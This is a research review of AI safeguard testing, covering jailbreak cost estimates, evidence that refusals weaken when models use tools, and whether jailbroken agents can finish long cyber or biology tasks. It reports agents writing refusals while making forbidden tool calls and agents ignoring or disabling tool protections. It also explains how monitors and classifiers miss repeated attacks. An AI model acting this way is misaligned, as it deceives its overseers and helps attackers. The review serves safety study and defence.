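Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field. An answer counted as a success if automated graders rated it as complying with the request, staying on the subject and containing at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. False positives were rare (2.3%), but the graders missed about 24% of the answers that people judged to be successes. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker. The test was entirely in chat, without tools.

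The $58 figure is the average cost of finding a technique that works in at least one of the five fields, not the price of help with a biological weapon. Cyber was the cheapest field, at $24, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but the technical results do not support that claim.

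The biology result is less reassuring than it looks, because the graders missed about a third of the real successes in that field. If this rate held throughout, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The threshold could still be reached, since ten expert designs passed it in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

Because the testers found nothing, the $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend. It applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be the most effective against well-defended models. An attacker with a better method might therefore succeed for less.

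Results like these also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* reported that Grok 4.6, the successor to Grok 4.5, did better than any other model on an outside firm's test of whether models refuse disguised biological hazards but still complete routine work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores can change from one day to the next, which suggests that providers adjust their safeguards without releasing new models.

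The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, of one or several messages, gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The equivalent figures were 2.3% and 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

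These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one biological answer from Astra after about 24 attempts, and from Gemini 4 Neon after about 11. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may ban the account first. One answer is also much less than the reliable help that FAR.AI's threshold requires, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

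### Agents that run biological software

The line between text and tool use is hardest to draw when an agent operates biological design software, which scientists use for tasks such as predicting protein structures and designing new molecules. A jailbroken agent connected to this software would act through tools, but it would produce a design that someone must still turn into a physical substance.

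Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from July 2026, describes two ways this combination could increase the risk. First, it could make it easier for people without training to cause harm. Many of these programs are hard to use, and a chatbot can explain which one to choose, how to prepare the data and what the results mean. An agent can do all of this itself, so the user no longer has to understand the explanation. Second, it could help experts produce something more dangerous than they otherwise could. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes the similar point that agents can now run some design work on their own and let experts test far more designs than before.

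The brief is mostly about what may happen. It cites evaluations in which agents chose and operated several biological tools, but it treats agents coordinating advanced tools across a whole project as a near-future development. The evidence on safeguards is more worrying because, according to the Forum, recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into individual tools.

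Some developers limit the danger by withholding details of their tools, but this fails if an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced a test of this ability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed with SecureBio.

Automated laboratories could remove some of the remaining manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into DNA experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells. A novice using the laboratory would rely on the skill of the people running it, who would have a chance to notice a suspicious request.

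The Forum recommends monitoring agents separately from chatbots, because the signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code and data access, with no single message that looks dangerous. But once the user has saved a finished design, the provider cannot recall it, just as it cannot recall an answer in a chat. Screening by companies that make DNA to order is one remaining safeguard. It can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from a chatbot or an agent. The Forum reports that, in recent tests, upgraded screening software caught some, but not all, of the dangerous sequences that AI had altered.

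## Do refusals learned in chat hold when a model has tools?

Refusals learned in chat often weaken when a model has tools. Developers teach models to refuse mainly through conversations, and customers then connect the same models to browsers, databases and payment systems. When researchers gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools, most models refused less often with tools. The size of the effect varied from about 2 percentage points to more than 80. Tools can therefore make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, as well as letting it do more when it complies.

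### The first browser tests

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. In 47 of them, the agent must write something harmful and send or post it. In the other 53, it must take actions that together do harm, such as repeatedly guessing someone's password. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tests could not affect real people, and they compared each task with a chat version. For example, a chatbot might be asked to write a blackmail message, and the browser agent to write it and send it to a given address.

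The team first made the requests without a jailbreak. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent, while agents running on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. After people jailbroke the agents by rewording the requests each agent had refused, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63, and the Claude 3 Opus agent attempted 40. These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent finished the task.

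Kumar and colleagues also tested whether tools or long inputs alone could explain the result. They gave the chat models imitation tools and, in a separate test, put the code of a long Wikipedia page before each request. Neither change made much difference, except that Gemini 1.5 refused less after the long page. The team concluded that developers had probably trained these models to refuse when calling tools, but not when working as full agents, which process long pages along with a record of their earlier actions.

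In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of a web agent one at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times each, and the chatbot clearly refused all 30 times. Repeating the user's goal in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) reduced clear refusals to 93.3%. Having the model choose its actions one step at a time reduced them to 73.3%, and adding a running record of pages and actions reduced them to 53.3%.

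The paper's main figure, that the agent followed 46.6% of malicious requests, counts every run without a refusal. The agent completed the harmful task in a third of runs. There were only 30 runs, so each accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and the effect of repeating the goal in the system prompt is a difference of two runs.

When the agent used real websites instead of imitations, clear refusals fell to 10%, but it completed the harmful task in only about 3% of runs, probably because real pages are harder to navigate. Tests on imitation sites may therefore make agents look both more cautious and more capable than they are.

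### The same request with and without tools

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured the effect on a larger scale, using 1,040 pairs of requests covering 13 kinds of harm. One request in each pair stated the harmful aim directly, and the other expressed it as a series of tool operations. For GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refusals fell from 85.2% of the direct requests to 45.0% of the tool-based ones. They fell from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

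Fraud and discrimination were among the most affected categories, and models complied with more than half of the tool versions, while refusal rates for hate speech stayed high. The paper attributes this to "procedural abstraction", or breaking a harmful aim into steps that each look legitimate. Refusals were therefore weakest for the kind of harm that most depends on tools, such as fraud. Looking up customers, creating accounts and transferring money are routine business tasks, and only the purpose of the whole sequence makes it criminal. Hate speech can't be broken up this way because the abusive words have to appear in the tool call, where the model can recognise them.

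The two requests in each pair are worded differently, so the milder wording may explain some of the fall. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the instructions and tools around it. The team, at KU Leuven, tested eight open-weight models on requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks.

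Instructions that described the model as an agent made little difference. But when the team showed a model the relevant tools and told it to answer in ordinary prose, refusals fell in all eight models. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, and most of the rest came from telling the model to act. The total fall ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. All but one of the models had refused about 90% or more of the requests in chat, so their chat scores were little help in predicting how differently they would behave with tools.

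The format of tool descriptions may be part of the reason. Developers usually write them in JSON, a notation of brackets and labels that programs can read. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent, and traced most of the change in its internal activity to this notation. When they rewrote the descriptions as plain text, harmful and harmless requests were again almost as easy to tell apart from the model's internal activity as they were in chat. Keeping the notation but replacing the words with nonsense helped much less. The researchers suggest that training teaches models to associate the notation with carrying out tasks, though they did not test that explanation.

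These results seem to conflict with the BrowserART finding that imitation tools alone made little difference. The choice of models may explain the conflict. Kumar and colleagues tested mostly large commercial models, whose developers could have trained them on harmful requests involving tools, while the two later studies looked for causes in smaller, open-weight models.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, because they found small effects in several large commercial models. They gave 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to do what a pickpocket in a photograph is doing. The models could zoom in, label objects, read text and run code on the image. All 11 refused less often with these tools, by an average of 5.7 points.

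The table compares results from four of the studies, converting Takehi and colleagues' failure rates into refusal rates.

| Model | Study | Refused without tools | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rodríguez and colleagues | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pan and colleagues | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Rodríguez and colleagues | 99.8% | 79.4% |
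| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* | 80.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Takehi and colleagues | 79.2% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Takehi and colleagues | 72.9% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Takehi and colleagues | 85.4% | 83.2% |

The fall for GPT-OSS-20b was twice as large in one study as in the other, so the effect depends on the test as well as the model. The small falls for the newest models may also reflect a milder test. Takehi and colleagues' tools only help a model examine an image before it writes an answer, and none of the tools could send money or delete a file.

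The refusal rate fell more in a commercial product than for any model in the team's own harness. The ordinary version of Gemini 3 Flash refused 66.9% of the requests, while the version Google offers with built-in image tools refused 51.8%, a fall of about 15 points.

### Requests that a model had already refused

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) directly measured what happens to particular requests refused in chat once a model has tools. A fall in the overall refusal rate doesn't show this. They used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and wrote each request in three versions: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools, with jailbreak-style pressure added. They then used fixed rules to check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or making a transfer without approval.

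When given tools, models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model, even without jailbreak-style pressure. Adding pressure raised the rate to 66% for Qwen3-14B, the highest in the study, and from 29% to 35% for Mistral-7B. It made no difference or slightly lowered the rate for the other three models, so most of the failures did not need a jailbreak.

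Command-R-7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Qwen3-14B refused a similar share of requests in chat but was about five times as likely to act on the ones it had refused.

Adding safety reminders to the system prompt lowered the rate for every model. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

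### Refusing in words while making the call

Kumar and colleagues saw browser agents write that they could not help and then continue with the task. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) focused on this behavior in *Mind the GAP*. They placed six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a law firm, and scored both the written answer and the tool calls in 17,420 runs.

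When instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions that stressed safety made such cases rarer, but 219 remained across the six models. A tester who read only the written answers would have counted all of these as successful refusals.

The scoring makes some of these cases look worse than they were. Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal by the final message, after the tool calls, and in four of the six workplaces they counted any call to a data-retrieval tool as forbidden. A model that opened a confidential file and then declined to reveal it would count as both refusing and breaking the rules. Opening the file may still be a breach, but it is less serious than revealing the contents. With neutral instructions, five of the models did reveal planted personal data in 42% to 57%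 of the runs with harmful requests, compared with 11% for Claude.

Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of these runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools, since it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly. But a successful refusal can also result in no tool call, so excluding those runs removes many of the cases in which Claude did the right thing.

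Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same split in seven small open-weight models. They gave each model a tool that could fetch web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their tool calls. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo.

Fetching a page is harmless by itself, so these calls matter mainly because of the answers that followed. After a call, the models gave a harmful answer about 75% of the time on average. Mistral-7B seldom fetched the page, but when it didn't, it still gave a harmful answer from memory nearly two thirds of the time.

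A model's actions can also differ from its words when nobody is trying to misuse it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models in 1,500 financial scenarios with fixed rules. Both followed the rules perfectly when they could only write. Once they could carry out transactions, they broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases, though the prompts contained no attack.

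### What changes inside the model?

One proposed explanation is that tools weaken an internal signal that leads a model to refuse. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and again over many harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a refusal direction. A new request gets a score for how far its own list lies along that direction:

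*refusal score = h · r / |r|*

Here *h* is the list for the new request, *r* is the refusal direction and |*r*| is its length. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If each list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (4, 0). A request represented as (4, 9) would score 4, close to the harmful average of 5, and its second number would not affect the score.

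In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing this component from a chat model's activity suppressed refusals and that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. If tools lowered the score, that could explain why refusals fail. Gupta and colleagues built on this work by testing five models, and in four of them the average score fell when the model had tools. In all five, a lower score predicted an unsafe call. When a run that ended in an unsafe call was paired with one that did not, the unsafe run had the lower score 76% to 86% of the time.

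To find out whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the team raised each score back to its level in chat. This prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in Gemma-3-27B, which had made few to begin with. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling the tool. When models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time.

Strengthening the signal further did more harm than good. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the legitimate ones. In Qwen3-14B, it turned half the outputs into nonsense. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls tools much more than whether those calls are safe.

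Pan and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to cancel the effect of JSON descriptions inside Llama-3.1-8B. A moderate correction raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%, but doubling the correction made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

They also tried a method that doesn't require access to a model's internal activity. The model first reads plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether the request is safe. It gets the JSON versions only if it approves. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%. But JSON may not be the main problem in every model. GPT-5.4-mini refused 66.4% of harmful requests when it made the same judgement with JSON descriptions and 57.4% with plain text, though it handled more requests correctly overall with plain text.

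The link between written refusals and tool calls also differs between models. When Nawal and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal as a model decided whether to call a tool, calls fell by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo but rose by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on written refusals had similarly uneven effects.

Rodríguez and colleagues propose instead that a model with tools still detects that a request is harmful but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. They found that a score based on chat still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when models had tools, with 76% to 91% accuracy on pairs of requests. But at the same level of detected harm, models refused less often with tools than in chat. The gap was widest for requests with the lowest levels of detected harm.

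The two explanations are closer than they sound, because Gupta and colleagues' "refusal direction" is the same as Rodríguez and colleagues' "harm direction". Both teams calculated it by comparing harmful and harmless requests, and both found that scores along it shifted when models had tools. But Rodríguez and colleagues also measured the shift along random directions and found it was just as large. The lower scores may therefore reflect a general change in how a model represents text when tools are present, rather than a specific loss of the signal to refuse.

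Another reason for caution is that, in Gupta and colleagues' own checks, removing the direction made Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B refuse more often in chat. If the direction simply controlled refusal, removing it should have made them refuse less often.

When a model with tools still refuses a request, its refusal seems easier to overcome than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues tested requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, using an automated attack that repeatedly alters text added to the request. Within 40 rounds, the attack overcame 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% in chat. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 25% and zero. The attack requires access to the model's internal calculations, so this result applies most directly to open-weight models.

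### When tool results accumulate

A model may also become less likely to refuse as it makes more tool calls, because the results separate the original request from its answer. Takehi and colleagues call this context dilution. They looked at requests that a model had refused without tools. The model nearly always refused again if it called no tools, but it complied more often with each additional call.

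That pattern could also arise because a model already inclined to help will probably call more tools. A second experiment gives better evidence. When the team repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, every model they tested refused more often, and the rate of failed refusals fell by 7.6% on average. This suggests that distance from the request causes part of the problem, though evidently not all of it.

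The content of the tool results seems to matter less. When the team replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, models failed to refuse at almost the same rate (34.2% and 34.0%). Length alone doesn't seem to be enough to weaken refusals, since a long Wikipedia page had little effect on most of the models in the BrowserART tests. The cause may be the model's own series of actions, which would fit Chiang and colleagues' finding that clear refusals fell by 20 points when they gave the model a record of its pages and actions.

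This could make long attacks easier to sustain. A small chance of refusal at every step adds up over a long task, but if refusals become rarer as tool results accumulate, the model is less likely to stop the attack at later steps than at early ones. Takehi and colleagues studied much shorter tasks that ended in written answers, so their results don't show whether this happens in a long attack.

### How far does the evidence reach?

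Most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because these experiments require access to a model's internal activity, which commercial providers rarely allow. Open-weight models that researchers run themselves also lack the safety classifiers that a provider may add. Rodríguez and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues mostly switched off the modes in which a model reasons before answering, so their results may not apply to agents that plan before acting.

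Some apparent refusals in chat may only reflect a missing tool. If someone asks a chatbot to send a threatening email, it may reply that it cannot send emails. This reply doesn't show that the model judged the request harmful. If a study counts it as a refusal, the model will seem to lose a safeguard once it has an email tool.

Several teams took steps to avoid this problem. Nawal and colleagues left out such answers when they calculated the refusal direction, Gupta and colleagues wrote chat requests that didn't mention tools, and Rodríguez and colleagues compared only requests that didn't hint at a particular tool. The problem also cannot explain cases in which a model writes a refusal and makes the tool call in the same turn.

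Many of the studies used other models to grade written answers. Takehi and colleagues found that their grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 97% of 100 answers. Nawal and colleagues' grader, GPT-4o, agreed with a person on 86% of 400. Gupta and colleagues checked their grader, Claude Opus 5, against Claude Fable 5, which is from the same company and might make the same mistakes.

Errors of this size cannot explain a fall of 84 points, but they could matter for GPT-5.4's fall of 2.3 points if the grader scores answers written with tools differently from those written without them. It might, because answers written with tools look different, and even among refusals, 52% of them began by describing the image.

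The newest flagship models in any of these studies are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Takehi and colleagues tested them only with tools for examining images. The newest full-size commercial models tested with tools that could change records or reveal private data are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether their refusals hold up better with tools. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing them, because Cartagena and Teixeira's whole experiment took two days and about $120 in fees.

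## Can a jailbroken model still carry out a long task?

A screenshot of one forbidden answer shows that a model complied once. Breaking into a company's network can take dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and the attack can fail at any of them if the model refuses or makes a mistake it can't correct, or if a safety classifier blocks the exchange. One answer is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak could support a working attack. It doesn't show whether the jailbreak would work on the next request, and unless someone checks the answer, it doesn't show that the model is still competent.

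Capability retention is how well a model still performs after a jailbreak. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the jailbroken model's score with its score on the same tasks without the jailbreak, or on harmless versions of them. A jailbreak that makes a model work in a cipher or a rare language may reduce its capability, so that it complies with every request but writes programs that don't run.

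### How small failures add up

Suppose that every step of a task has the same chance of passing and that no step affects another. The chance of finishing the whole task is then

*chance of finishing = pⁿ*

where *p* is the chance of passing one step and *n* is the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 95% chance at each, the model finishes about 36% of the time. At 99% it finishes about 82% of the time.

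| Chance of passing each step | 1 step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Jailbreaks with these three rates would look almost the same in a test of single answers, but on a 100-step task the best would succeed nine times in ten and the worst almost never.

To pass a step, a model has to comply, do the work correctly and get past the classifiers. If it complies 99% of the time and manages each of the other two 98% of the time, it passes about 95% of steps. An attacker would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing a 20-step task, even though each rate is close to perfect.

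A universal jailbreak undermines the assumption that the steps are independent, because one technique gets many different requests past the same safeguards. If it has worked on the first five steps, it will probably work on the sixth. In the extreme case, the jailbreak works at every step in 95 of 100 attempts and at no step in the other five. The average chance of passing a step is still 95%, and the chance of finishing the task is also 95%. With a real jailbreak, the chance of finishing the task in this example is probably between 36%, the figure for independent steps, and 95%.

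The same problem affects a defence that gets several chances to catch an attack. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the company's pre-release safety tests of the model, reports that OpenAI's real-time monitor caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples. If an attack contained three such exchanges and the monitor's misses were independent, all three would get through only about 0.7% of the time. But a jailbreak that exploited the same blind spot each time could get all three through almost as easily as one.

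The links between steps can also help the defender, because a classifier can take the earlier conversation into account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes results from ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Someone who tested the model for ten turns might have concluded that nothing was blocking it. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that attacked these safeguards, found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

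### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's refusals and its competence separately. The benchmark has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended form, and each form comes with and without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440 tasks.

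Each task requires two to eight different tools, and the agent usually has to use the result of one call in the next. In one fraud task, for instance, the agent must find a passport forger and email an order. The tools are synthetic, so they return prepared results and affect nothing outside the test. The search tool returns invented websites, and the email tool returns a confirmation without sending a message.

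Each harmful task has a benign counterpart on the same subject. For example, the counterpart to ordering a fake passport is finding a consulate's website and emailing to report a lost passport. If an agent can do the harmless version but not the harmful one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

Each task has a checklist that gives partial credit for steps such as calling the right tools in the right order and emailing the right address. Another model judges only narrow questions, such as whether the email includes a request for a passport. The harm score is the average result. The team also counted refusals anywhere in the run, since an agent may make several tool calls before it refuses. They calculated a second harm score that excludes refused tasks.

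In 2024 the team tested 15 models with a single jailbreak, which it had adapted from one for chatbots with only minor changes. The results for four of the models show how differently it affected them:

| Model | Refused without jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak | Harm score without jailbreak | Harm score with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
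| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 80.5% |

Mistral Large 2 complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak had little room to increase compliance and slightly lowered the model's score. Once jailbroken, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused fewer requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did less harm because it was worse at the tasks it accepted.

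The jailbreak reduced the models' competence only slightly. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the benign ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, respectively. Attackers could also improve their results by trying again. Running each task five times with some randomness and keeping the best score raised Claude's average from 65.1% to 79.7%.

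Leaving out refused tasks can distort the comparison, since the tasks a model accepts may be easier than the ones it refuses. In Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a public leaderboard of results without a jailbreak, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88% of the harmful tasks and scored 92% on the rest, compared with 80% on the benign tasks it accepted. The model was presumably no better at harmful tasks than at benign ones. The distortion should be smaller in the jailbreak results, because the jailbroken models refused far fewer tasks.

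The leaderboard also shows why a low harm score can be misleading. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest harm score of the six models listed, at 7.5%, although it refused less often than Claude. It scored only 31% on the benign tasks it accepted, so its harm score was low partly because it used tools poorly. A model that refused as often but used tools better would have done more harm.

AgentHarm can't show whether a jailbreak would keep working throughout a real attack. Its tasks use about 3.5 different tools on average, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe them as relatively easy. If a jailbroken model had an independent 99% chance of complying at each step, it would complete a 4-step task 96% of the time but a 200-step attack only 13% of the time. A weakness that would usually stop the longer attack could therefore barely affect the AgentHarm score.

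### Hundreds of tool calls

OpenAI ran a much longer test on GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it in July 2026. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark where a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a short description. An attacker had to keep getting past the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls.

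| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched on | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows measure capability retention, and the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capabilities. This fits *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which reports that stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken. Such a small loss would therefore have given little protection here.

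Most of the protection came from blocking. With blocking on, the attacker could complete only about one in eight of the tasks the jailbroken model could solve. This is compatible with a jailbreak that almost always works in a single exchange, because a small chance of a block at each call adds up over hundreds of calls.

The final 0% applies to one jailbreak that OpenAI had already studied. It shows that the company fixed that weakness, but a new jailbreak could do better. CyberGym also tests only part of an attack. Finding a known flaw in a copy of the software is easier than breaking into a defended network. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own.

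### The UK institute's tests

AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of three leading models in the spring and summer of 2026. The Decoder reported the results for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic and OpenAI included AISI's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in their system cards.

| Model | What AISI achieved | Long tasks with tools | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak in six hours | It also worked in multi-step agent tasks | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
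| Claude Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single answers within a few hours | After about two more days, it sometimes allowed several harmful tool calls | Testing continued at release, and Anthropic planned further changes |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Some allowed long tasks, such as developing exploits | OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected to find similar ones |

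The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. AISI couldn't check the final safeguards because of a configuration problem, so it couldn't confirm whether OpenAI's updates stopped the jailbreak.

The Fable 5 result is the clearest case of a jailbreak that worked much better for answers than for actions. When Anthropic released the model, AISI had not got it to complete long tasks reliably. CNAS, which proposes rating jailbreaks partly by their depth, accurately reports that AISI extended the jailbreak to agents within days. But its summary omits the unreliability on long tasks, which matters most for judging how useful the jailbreak would be in an attack.

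Anthropic may have made long tasks harder on purpose. It trained the classifiers mostly on longer agentic tasks because it considered these the main route to widespread abuse. But AISI was still modifying its method when the model came out, and it thought the changes might make it possible to complete tasks.

AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 provide stronger evidence that a jailbreak can keep working throughout a long task. Its jailbreaks seemed to make the model comply without lowering its performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills. Unlike criminals, however, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Without that information, finding the jailbreaks would probably have taken longer.

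These times are a poor guide to which model is safest. AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with those for other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

A model can also fail at a long task when no safeguards block it. AISI separately tested early versions of Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, on simulated company networks. The model completed the whole attack on one weakly protected network in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, no model AISI had tested got past step 21 of 23. Neither network had people defending it.

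### When a block does not end the attack

Anthropic tried to separate skill from safeguards by testing models on tasks that its older models could usually complete. An automated attacker, itself a Claude model with its refusals removed, had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete each task. If blocked, it could return to an earlier point and try something else. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Since Fable 5 is the most capable of the three, the drop must come from its safeguards.

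Human attackers also struggled to get long tasks past the safeguards. In a public contest run with Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a particular task. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point after a block, so a well-equipped attacker might do better. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, used Opus 4.8 with these safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. In another five days, it got answers to some single requests but found no universal jailbreak.

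Opus 4.8 is also the older model that usually takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, so a blocked attacker may be able to continue with it. How much capability the attacker loses depends on the task. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

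### Newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, but it gives no figure for those tasks. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure the model's refusals, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers.

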